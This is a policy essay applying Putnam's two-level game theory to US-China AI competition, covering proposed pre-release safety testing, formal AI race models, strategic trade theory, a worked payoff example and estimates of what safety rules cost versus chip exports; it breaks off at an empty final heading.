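# Racing abroad while regulating at home: two-level games in AI competition between states

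## What are the two games a state plays over AI?

States that compete over artificial intelligence, mainly the United States and China, also regulate the companies that build it. Each government wants its own firms ahead, and each decides how much testing, reporting and security to require of them. These two roles interfere with each other because a domestic safety rule can also change how fast a company advances relative to foreign rivals. Scholars of diplomacy use the term "two-level game" for a negotiation in which a government must satisfy foreign counterparts and domestic groups with the same decision.

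A bill before the US Congress shows the overlap. On November 10, 2026, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in the House of Representatives. According to *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, in the trade outlet MeriTalk, developers of the most powerful models would have to let the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, examine each model before its first release and after any substantial change. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by 30, and the developer could generally release the model only after acting on its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

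The bill is a safety mandate, meaning a binding domestic rule that makes AI developers test, report, secure or hold back systems. While an American model is under review for up to 60 days, a foreign competitor outside the law can release whatever it likes. The American developer can work on its next model during the review, so it need not fall behind by the full length of the delay. Gottheimer appeals to both safety and competition. He announced the bill together with another that would keep Chinese-developed AI off federal systems, and *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* (New Jersey 101.5) quotes him as wanting to "win the race the right way".

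The rule in force is weaker. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Gottheimer objected the same month, in the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), that a purely voluntary framework leaves AI a "Wild West". The 30-day limit was itself negotiated. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

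### Putnam's two tables

The framework comes from the political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), which pictures a national leader sitting at two tables. At the international table (Level I), the leader bargains with foreign counterparts. Each government then needs approval at home, so the leader also sits at a domestic table (Level II) with legislators, party figures, agencies and interest groups. The leader can vary his rhetoric a little between the tables but must make the same move at both. As Putnam puts it, "either energy prices rise or they don't", and a move that makes sense at one table may be ruinous at the other.

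The energy prices come from his main example, the 1978 Bonn summit of the leading industrial democracies. The United States wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies to help the West recover from the first oil shock. The Germans and Japanese did not see why careful managers should bail out spendthrifts, and Chancellor Helmut Schmidt led the complaints about how much oil America imported. In the deal they reached at Bonn, Schmidt agreed to extra fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national product, Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and President Jimmy Carter committed to lifting controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980.

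Governments carried out nearly all of the package. Putnam's explanation is that in each country a faction already wanted what the foreigners were demanding but was losing at home. In Germany the unions, the Social Democrats and officials in the Chancellor's Office favored stimulus, while the Finance Ministry and the central bank opposed it. Schmidt privately favored it too, though he posed as reluctant to the end. In Japan the trade ministry and business interests faced a stubborn Ministry of Finance. In Washington, economic officials wanted a tougher energy policy than Congress or the president's political aides would accept, and American negotiators occasionally invited their counterparts to press the United States harder.

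The deal gave Washington an option that no domestic vote could have produced: higher oil prices together with faster growth abroad and the export jobs that come with it. Nobody there had to like expensive oil to accept the package. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage. He concludes that neither the domestic factions nor the foreign pressure would have succeeded alone, though he concedes that such a counterfactual is hard to establish. One successful summit is also little evidence of how often such linkage works. Still, it could happen with AI. People who want mandatory testing but lack the votes for it might find them if a rival government offered something in return.

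Putnam uses "ratification" broadly, to cover any domestic decision, formal or informal, that is needed to approve or carry out an agreement. A Senate vote on a treaty counts, and so does a labor union's cooperation with an austerity program that could fail without it. Ratification doesn't have to be democratic. Putnam's example is the special role that Japan's military had in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. By this definition, Beijing needs ratification at home just as Washington does.

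A country's win-set is the set of international agreements that its domestic groups would accept over no agreement. Two governments can settle only where their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely, though a small one may help a negotiator get better terms. Division at home does not always shrink the win-set. Suppose 45 percent of constituents want treaty A but would rather have nothing than treaty B, another 45 percent want B but would rather have nothing than A, and the last 10 percent prefer B but would take either over nothing. Each treaty then beats no agreement by 55 to 45, so either could pass. If instead 90 percent want A and reject B, only A will pass. This is relevant to AI rules, which some domestic groups think are too harsh and others too weak.

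Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it benefits from cheating, from involuntary defection, in which it fails to deliver because domestic approval or compliance fails. The negotiators at Bonn worried mostly about the second. Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter moved on oil prices. This gave him every opportunity to cheat, but his partners mainly doubted that he could get the policy past his opponents at home. He eventually did it by administrative action. An American president who promised China today that no powerful model would be released without government testing would have a similar difficulty, since Executive Order 14409 lets developers decline the testing. If the promise were broken, Beijing might not be able to tell whether the president had been unable to keep it or had chosen not to.

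### Who sits at the domestic table

Developers have the most to lose from a rule and know the most about the technology, and some have begun to draft rules themselves. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a draft that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shared with members of Congress. The bill would require testing, public safety plans and outside evaluators. But only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, by asking a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The NSA would have no power to stop a release, which is roughly the reverse of Gottheimer's bill.

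Chip makers also have customers in the rival country. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, though none had shipped. By the end of November lawmakers from both parties wanted tighter limits in the annual defense bill.

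Congress contains several players. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block models, in a draft that would also override state AI laws. A House draft, covered by Roll Call in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have set state laws aside for three years. State governments are therefore players too, since they have power over developers, but they take no part in international negotiations. Lau and colleagues think the states may now move faster than Congress, where Democrats won both chambers in November but face a Republican president.

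The armed forces help regulate AI as well as buy it. Under the June order, the director of the NSA, which is part of the Department of War, determines which models count as "covered frontier models". The NSA both attacks and defends computer networks, so it has its own uses for the capabilities it would screen for.

There is strong evidence that voters also care about AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and counts over 40 successful ballot measures to restrict data centers. These results are rather weak evidence that voters want pre-release testing, because a new data center raises local worries about power and water that have nothing to do with dangerous models.

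China's domestic game has different players. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the internet regulator, the ministries for industry, science, foreign affairs and state security, the planning commission, the police and the People's Liberation Army, and reports that none has clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models. It describes a similar gap in Washington, where most of the officials who know how to test models lack the power to act on the results.

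### Where a race differs from a negotiation

The governments in Putnam's model are trying to reach an agreement. In an AI race, governments affect each other even when they aren't negotiating, because any rule that speeds up or slows down one country's firms changes the other country's position as soon as it takes effect.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that US government action in June 2026 took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days. Asia Society describes an order under export-control law that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, out of concern that hostile users could get around its safeguards. It suggests that the order may have pushed foreign companies and leaders to look at Chinese open-source models instead. If so, an American security measure helped Chinese developers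 without any request from Beijing.

In a footnote, Putnam mentions a looser idea that fits AI competition better and applies even when no treaty is on offer. James Alt and Barry Eichengreen wrote about "overlapping" games, in which one player faces different opponents at the same time and its strategy in one game limits what it can do in the other.

The companies that bargain with a government over regulation at home are also the ones competing in the international race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on role-playing exercises about AI development. In most of them, states raced through companies by backing them, funding them or buying their services. States competed directly in a large minority of games. These exercises show what informed players find plausible, which is weaker than evidence of what governments do. But if the pattern is right,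 a government that regulates a developer also relies on it, and the developer knows this when it objects to a rule. Formal race models can help assess how much that matters.

### Why safety can cost speed

Testing a model for dangerous behavior takes time and uses engineers and computers that could otherwise make the model more capable. A developer also earns nothing from a finished model while holding it back.

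*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats alignment, the work of getting a system to do what people intend, as slowing the growth of capability. It also assumes that a state measures its security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under these assumptions, a state that pauses alone always loses security, so both sides cut safety work to the minimum. The conclusion depends on this measure of security, which leaves out any harm that an unsafe system might do to its own country. The assumption that alignment slows capability is also open to dispute. A supporter of a "kill switch" bill, quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, presents the power to deactivate dangerous systems as a condition of American leadership in AI.

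Even if safety does slow AI development, whether states must race depends on how each government ranks the possible outcomes, and the answer differs between two standard games. In the table, 4 is the best outcome for a state and 1 the worst.

| This state | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 3 | 4 |
| Lax | Strict | 4 | 3 |
| Lax | Lax | 2 | 2 |
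| Strict | Lax | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by being lax whatever the other does, so both end up lax even though both would have preferred joint strictness. In an assurance game, a state would rather match a strict rival than exploit it, so it wants to be strict if and only if it expects its rival to be strict. Joint strictness and joint laxity are then both stable, and which one results depends on what each state believes about the other.

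*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is an assurance game (its term is "trust dilemma"), because racing is so dangerous that even the leading state should prefer mutual restraint. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for the assurance game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that the type of game depends on the capability gap between the two states, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and how uncertain everyone is. This position seems the most sensible, since nobody has measured the danger that *The Manhattan Trap* relies on.

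There may even be no dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose the unsafe option can each expect 68 points if nothing goes wrong, compared with 59 for two who always choose the safe one. The unsafe pair does worse only if the chance of losing everything exceeds about 13 percent. A government that believes the risk is below its own equivalent of that threshold will see no point in joint restraint, however much it trusts the other side.

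### Three claims about safety mandates

The most familiar claim is that a state that adopts a strict safety mandate alone lowers its chance of leading the race. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China* reports that Trump often makes this argument, but counters that slowing American AI would also slow China's. If so, the disadvantage would be smaller than it looks.

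A second claim is that the mandate is a bargaining chip, a policy that a government can credibly offer to adopt, keep or drop in return for a concession. The domestic game matters most here, because Washington cannot credibly offer a testing law that Congress will not pass, or the repeal of one that voters insist on keeping.

The remaining claim is that a mandate can work as a costly signal, an act that reveals a government's intentions because a government with other intentions would not accept the sacrifice it requires. In a prisoner's dilemma the signal would achieve little by itself, since a rival that believed it would still prefer to be lax. In an assurance game it could be decisive, because the rival would prefer to be strict if it expected the other state to be strict. Since a mandate with no drawbacks would reveal nothing, anyone who defends one as a signal has to accept that it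 has a real drawback, most likely the lost speed that its opponents complain about.

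## How does domestic politics change the race between states?

If a safety mandate slows a country's developers, the lost speed matters in the race only to the extent that it changes who wins, and it matters more the worse it is to lose. Formal race models quantify both factors. Of the four that bear on AI safety rules, two treat each state as a single decision-maker and two treat AI developers as the players. None includes the domestic negotiations in which a government must win approval for its safety policy.

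### Why competitors cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) has the simplest of the four models. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

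A team gets 1 if its own system succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

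When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, where e is the enmity between teams. The same cut makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n when there are n teams. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), capped at 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity rises, as more teams join, and as cutting safety gives a bigger advantage. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams are both fully safe, while five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4 and cause a disaster 60 percent of the time.

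Better information about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give no risk if capabilities are unknown to everyone, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if both teams know both. A team that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But when μ is 1 and e is 0.5, the risk is lower if both teams know both capabilities (42 percent) than if each knows only its own (56 percent), so these results don't support secrecy in general.

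Policy can change enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the same model to firms that promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. The promise narrows the gap between winner and loser, so the firms choose more safety, as if they disliked each other less. Enmity may also differ within a country. A company that would lose customers to a foreign competitor and a government that fears for its security can see the same foreign victory very differently, and a model with one player per country cannot represent that difference.

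### When a small lead decides the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption and make the players two states. Net performance, k, is still capability minus safety, but the better performer is now only more likely to win:

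P(state 1 wins) = exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

The parameter m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0 the winner is a coin toss, and as m grows, even the smallest lead becomes enough to win. If two equally capable states have safety levels of 0.9 and 0.7, the safer one gives up 0.2 more performance than its rival. It wins 40 percent of the time at m = 2, 23 percent at m = 6 and 12 percent at m = 10. How much a safety mandate handicaps a country therefore depends on how decisive the race is as well as on the mandate.

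Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were far more certain that a bomb was feasible. The United States then raised spending on the project to 0.4 percent of GDP and went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The timing fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have sped up the project regardless of whether a bomb seemed more feasible.

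In the model, the effect of information also depends on decisiveness. When states learn a rival's capability, both relax if the gap is wide and cut safety if it is narrow. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as their example of a state that wrongly believed it was behind. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40, and it learned that the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the mistaken belief as the state's, but the Air Force stood to get new missiles if the government believed its estimate. In a two-level game, a government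 often gets its information about a rival from domestic players with a stake in what it concludes.

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend it so that the loser's safety counts too, which seems closer to AI, where every competitor releases systems along the way. Both states then choose less safety than in the basic model, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This matters for safety mandates because some of the benefit of an American testing rule would go to people in other countries, who have no part in the domestic bargaining over it.

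The model comes closest to domestic politics when it varies regime type. It assumes that disasters harm autocratic governments less than democratic ones, by analogy with evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. A democracy then chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. But regime type changes only how much a disaster harms the government. The model includes no legislators or companies whose agreement the government needs.

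### Whether the state that is behind will gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models when a state deploys a technology before it understands the risks. Two states, again treated as single actors, move up through three levels of knowledge, with a fixed chance of advancing in each period. At the third level, a state has mastered the technology and can use it without risk. In each period, a state either waits or deploys. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster.

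A state that is one level behind has no weaker version to fall back on, so it can either wait or deploy something it barely understands. Its choice depends mainly on the product of enmity and the chance that a basic version of the technology would end the race. If the product is high, the laggard deploys, and a race with a gap is more dangerous than a tie. If it is moderate, the laggard waits until it has caught up, and a tie is more dangerous. If it is very low, neither state deploys anything until it has mastered the technology. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern only for some values of the other parameters, but their numerical calculations suggest that the danger from a hostile and capable laggard holds more widely.

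This seems to contradict the other two models, in which states that know each other's capabilities take the most risk when they are close. The results differ because the models treat a state that is behind differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that is far enough behind cannot win even by abandoning safety. Stafford and colleagues give a laggard some chance of finishing in any period, however far ahead its rival is, and a state that has caught up can wait because waiting makes the technology safer.

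This disagreement matters for a leading country considering a mandate. If the mandate slows the leader and narrows the gap, one line of models predicts that both sides will cut more corners, while the other predicts that a hostile laggard might become more careful. Nobody knows which fits AI better, so it is hard to say whether slowing the leader would make the race more dangerous, let alone by how much.

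Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version causes a disaster less than about 17 percent of the time, both states always deploy it. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can hold back. Above 20 percent, both states wait, then use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore lead both states to deploy a version they would otherwise not have used. These results describe the least dangerous equilibrium in each case, so real states might do worse. A mandate that forbids the riskiest version would avoid this problem, but one that only makes it somewhat safer might not.

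### Regulators without a country

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models AI developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. The model also includes something like a regulator. This "principal", which could be a government, wants to prevent a disaster and can change what each developer pays.

The result depends on θ, the rate at which safety gets harder as systems get more powerful. Two other parameters, α and β, measure how well safety and performance respond to extra computing power. If identical developers all face the same price for computing power, raising it makes disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its spending on everything. If θ = 2, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 29 percent, because the gain in performance makes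 safety harder by more than the extra safety spending can offset. If θ = 0.5, they rise by about 19 percent. Cheaper computing power therefore makes disaster more likely in the first case and less likely in the second.

Subsidies are less predictable. A large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its competitors can no longer keep up and it can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy can have the opposite effect by intensifying the competition. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically at many points but did not prove them. The result about large subsidies assumes that the favored developer wants performance only to beat its competitors. A developer that also wanted a more powerful system for its own sake might not spend the money on safety.

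The principal in these models is a regulator that cares about safety and has no rival abroad. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that countries may regulate too little in order to outcompete each other, and note that an earlier model of taxes on unsafe AI development, by Han and colleagues (2021), left out international competition. The two models of races between states include a foreign rival but no companies to regulate. Economists who study trade have been combining regulation of companies with rivalry between states since the 1980s.

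### Governments that regulate their own exporters

Strategic trade theory is about industries in which a few firms from different countries compete, so that each firm's profit depends on what the others do. Spencer and Brander, in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (1983), modeled governments that subsidize research and exports in such industries. The governments set their policies before the firms act, which changes how the firms compete. Each country has a reason to subsidize, but they would be better off together if none did.

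*Strategic Trade Policy* (Brander, 1995) gives a small numerical example in which a home firm and a foreign firm each choose between two actions, such as high or low output. Without intervention, the foreign firm chooses high output, the home firm chooses low output, and the home country gains nothing. With a subsidy, the home firm chooses high output whatever the foreign firm does, so the foreign firm switches to low output and the home country gains 2. For any given pair of choices by the firms, the home country would do better without the subsidy, so it benefits only because the subsidy changes what the foreign firm does.

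But once the foreign firm has retreated, the home government would gain 3 instead of 2 by withdrawing the subsidy. A foreign firm that expected this would not have retreated, so the policy works only if the government can commit to it. Putnam's domestic table matters here because a policy that Congress has passed is harder to withdraw than one a president can revoke alone.

A lax safety rule can serve as a hidden subsidy. Barrett (1994), in *Strategic Environmental-Policy and International-Trade*, shows that governments may set pollution standards for exporting industries so weak that an extra unit of pollution does more damage than it would cost to prevent. However, he also finds that an export or research subsidy helps the industry more efficiently. The same reasoning would apply to AI. A government that wants its developers to lead could subsidize their computing power and keep its testing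 rules. The subsidies could still set off a contest between governments, because intervention by more than one government can create a prisoner's dilemma, as Spencer and Brander (2008) note in *Strategic trade policy*.

Governments can also have reason to regulate too much. Barrett finds that strong standards may be optimal under some forms of competition. Ulph, in *Strategic Environmental Policy and International Trade*, finds that governments make environmental policy too tough when firms compete on price and only governments act strategically. A strict rule raises the home firm's costs and therefore its price. Its foreign competitor can then charge more too, and both firms earn more at the expense of their customers. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a lax rule is more attractive because it lets the home firm expand while the foreign firm contracts.

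It isn't clear which of these cases AI resembles. Companies that sell access to similar models compete partly on price, so some strict rules might cost them less than they claim. A race to be first to a powerful military or scientific capability is different, because the prize goes to whoever gets there first and there may be no price to raise. A government that loosens its rules in such a race may hope its rival will retreat, as the foreign firm does in Brander's example, but the rival might cut its own safety measures instead.

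Kennedy (1994), in *Equilibrium Pollution Taxes in Open Economies with Imperfect Competition*, separates two pressures on pollution taxes. Governments lower them to win profits from foreign competitors, and raise them to push polluting production abroad. The second pressure probably exists for data centers, because a data center built abroad doesn't use local power and water. It largely disappears for a disaster that would harm every country, because an American government gains little protection from a dangerous system by having someone else build it. The pressure to regulate loosely would then have less to offset it for the most serious risks than for local nuisances.

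Even these models have a regulator without politics. Brander assumes that governments maximize national welfare and deliberately leaves out voting and lobbying.

### A worked illustration

In this example, whose numbers are invented for illustration, two equally capable states each choose a strict or a lax safety mandate. For each government, winning the race is worth 100, a rival's win is worth 20, and a disaster is worth 0. The winner's system is safe with probability 0.9 if the winner was strict and 0.7 if it was lax. When both have the same standard, each wins half the time. A state that is strict alone wins with probability q, so its handicap is 0.5 − q.

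If both states are strict, each expects 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 54. If both are lax, each expects 0.7 × 60 = 42. If only one is strict, it expects 90 if it wins and 14 if its rival wins. With a probability q of winning, the strict state therefore expects 90q + 14(1 − q) = 14 + 76q, and its lax rival expects 70(1 − q) + 18q = 70 − 52q.

Each government can then compare its options:

- If the rival is strict, being strict is better when 54 > 70 − 52q, which means q > 0.308.
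- If the rival is lax, being strict is better when 14 + 76q > 42, which means q > 0.368.

Above 0.368, where a strict mandate lowers the chance of winning by less than about 13 percentage points, strictness is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the mandate is worth adopting alone. Between 0.308 and 0.368, the states are in an assurance game, where each wants to match the other. Below 0.308, where the mandate lowers the chance of winning by more than about 19 points, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whether real mandates have effects close to these sizes is an empirical question.

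The table shows how much a government gains by being strict instead of lax.

| q | Gain if the rival is strict | Gain if the rival is lax | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −5.6 | −12.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.25 | −3.0 | −9.0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.34 | +1.7 | −2.2 | Assurance game |
| 0.40 | +4.8 | +2.4 | Strict is always better |
| 0.45 | +7.4 | +6.2 | Strict is always better |

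The example is a two-option version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, with enmity at 0.8. In their formula, strictness is always better if decisiveness is below about 2.7, and the prisoner's dilemma begins at about 4.1. Enmity matters at least as much as decisiveness. If a rival's win were worth 60 instead of 20, there would be no prisoner's dilemma at any value of q, because joint strictness would be worth 72 to each government, while being lax against a strict rival would be worth at most 70, even if it made victory certain.

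Moving first, like sending a costly signal, helps mainly in the assurance game, where a government that publicly committed to strictness would get 54 instead of the 42 it gets when both states are lax. A mandate that binds only while the rival has a comparable one could also help in the prisoner's dilemma, because it removes the chance to exploit a strict state.

### Adding the domestic table

So far each government has cared only about the race. Now suppose that strictness also brings a government a domestic loss or reward, such as less campaign money or extra votes. This must be separate from the fear of disaster, which the payoffs already include. A domestic reward raises both gains in the table by the same amount, and a domestic loss lowers them.

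At q = 0.40, both governments would be strict without an agreement. Suppose lobbying by developers lowers a strict government's payoff by 5. If its rival is strict, a government then gets 49 from being strict and 49.2 from being lax. If its rival is lax, it gets 39.4 from being strict and 42 from being lax. Being lax is better in both cases, so both states end up lax, and the chance of disaster rises from 10 to 30 percent.

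In this case domestic politics creates the race, because neither state would cut safety without the lobbying. The cost of 5 is only a sixteenth of the difference between winning and losing, yet each country's expected payoff from the race falls by 12. A foreign observer would see two states cutting safety to get ahead of each other and might wrongly conclude that the rivalry forced them to.

If the cost is below 2.4, it changes nothing. Between 2.4 and 4.8, it produces an assurance game, in which the two governments could still settle on strictness if they trusted each other. From 4.8 to 12, it produces a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would need an agreement that each could enforce. Above 12, a government would prefer joint laxness to joint strictness and would refuse even an agreement it trusted completely. In Putnam's terms, lobbying has then shrunk the win-set until it no longer includes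 joint strictness.

Lobbying in only one country also harms the other. If just one government faces the cost of 5 at q = 0.40, it goes lax while its rival stays strict. The country with the lobby then expects 49.2 from the race and the strict country 44.4, compared with 54 each if both were strict. The strict country loses about twice as much as the country with the lobby, even though it has no influence over that lobby.

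Domestic politics can also help. At q = 0.25 the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, where joint strictness is worth 54 but a government can get 57 by being lax against a strict rival. If voters in both countries reward strictness with an extra 4, joint strictness is worth 58, and neither government gains by being lax against a strict rival. Against a lax rival, strictness is still worth less than laxness (37 compared with 42), so the game becomes an assurance game, in which each government does best by matching the other.

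Both governments may still be lax, because joint laxness is still stable. If only one country's voters offered the reward, the other government would still prefer to be lax, and both would end up lax. A reward of more than 9 would make the first government strict on its own, but its country would then expect 33 from the race, while its rival would expect 57. People who want stricter AI rules in one country therefore have a reason to care about public opinion in the other, even if they don't care about its welfare.

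The example shows that fairly small domestic payoffs can change the type of game when q is close to a threshold. With no handicap (q = 0.5), a lobbying cost would have to exceed 10 to make any difference. The example doesn't show whether lobbying or public support is more powerful.

### Unequal states, repeated races and weak enforcement

The two states in the example are equally capable, which the United States and China may not be. Suppose one state would win 60 percent of the time under equal standards, and that being strict alone cuts either state's odds of winning to a third of what they would otherwise be, as it does at q = 0.25. The leader expects a payoff of 61.2 if both are strict and 60.5 if it alone is lax, so it prefers to be strict when its rival is. The laggard expects 46.8 if both are strict and 52.7 if it alone is lax, so it would cheat. A general agreement to be strict would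 probably fail, and the leader would need to offer the laggard something extra.

The example also assumes a single contest, but developers release new models every few months. If the same contest at q = 0.25 were repeated indefinitely, a government could stay strict until its rival cheated and then turn lax for good. A government that cheated would gain 3 once and then lose 12 in every later round. Joint strictness could then last if each government gave the next round at least a fifth of the weight of the current one. That threshold seems low, but the strategy requires each side to notice cheating quickly. It also fails if one round could bring a permanent victory or a disaster, since there might be no later rounds in which to punish cheating. A president near the end of a term may put little weight on rounds that a successor will play.

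Finally, in the example, a government is either strict or lax. In reality, a government may pass a strict law and then fail to enforce it, or its developers may evade it. In the assurance game that voters created at q = 0.25, each government gains 1 by being strict if its rival turns out to be strict, and loses 5 if the rival turns out to be lax. So it should be strict only if it thinks the rival's rules have at least an 83 percent chance of working. A rival that meant to be strict but failed to control its developers one time in five would not meet that threshold.

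## Do domestic safety rules put a country's AI firms behind?

How much a strict mandate lowers a country's chance of leading the race depends on what it requires. A rule can cost developers money, delay their products, stop them from offering certain capabilities, or make their customers slower to adopt AI. These effects differ greatly in size. Testing a model costs little compared with training it, but a law that halted training for six months could erase most of the lead that American developers have over Chinese ones.

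### What testing and disclosure cost

In a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of AI safety rules. He considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball. These mostly require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and report dangerous results to the government.

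To estimate the cost of testing, Alexander starts with two nonprofits that do similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, and guesses that they spend $5 million and $15 million a year. Large companies pay higher salaries, so he allows $25 million. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, which makes testing at most a thousandth of the training cost. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1 percent of the training cost instead. He adds another 1 percent for the rules he expects campaigners to ask for next, such as outside audits. By his count, American companies had ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones. If the rules raise American companies' training costs by 2 percent, they can train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of ten times.

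The inputs are guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. Computing power has to multiply for capability to rise steadily, so the ratio is easier to judge when converted into time. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, or 3.25 months for each doubling. At this rate, a 2 percent rise in training costs sets a developer back about three days. If Alexander's figure is ten times too low and the rise is 20 percent, the developer loses 26 days.

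This calculation does not depend on the size of the American advantage in computing power, for which estimates vary. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put it at only about five times in 2025. It also argues that the computing power devoted to a single project is what matters, so China could catch up by concentrating its chips better.

### What chip exports do to the same balance

Export controls have a much larger effect than safety rules. Alexander cites IFP's projections of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China, and with smuggling at its usual rate, ten times. If Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips, the ratio would fall to about two. Going from ten to two would set the United States back about 7.5 months at IFP's rate, compared with three days for the safety rules. The projections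 cover only one year's additions, so the ratio of total computing power would shift more slowly. Still, Alexander has a point that some opponents of safety rules say they worry about China but support the chip sales.

Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that export controls and a shortage of capital both limit the computing power of Chinese labs. More recently, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centers elsewhere in Asia, and the developer Zhipu (Z.ai) reportedly delayed its releases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence argues instead that China's progress casts doubt on the controls. But Chinese developers might have progressed even faster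 without them.

### How large the lead is

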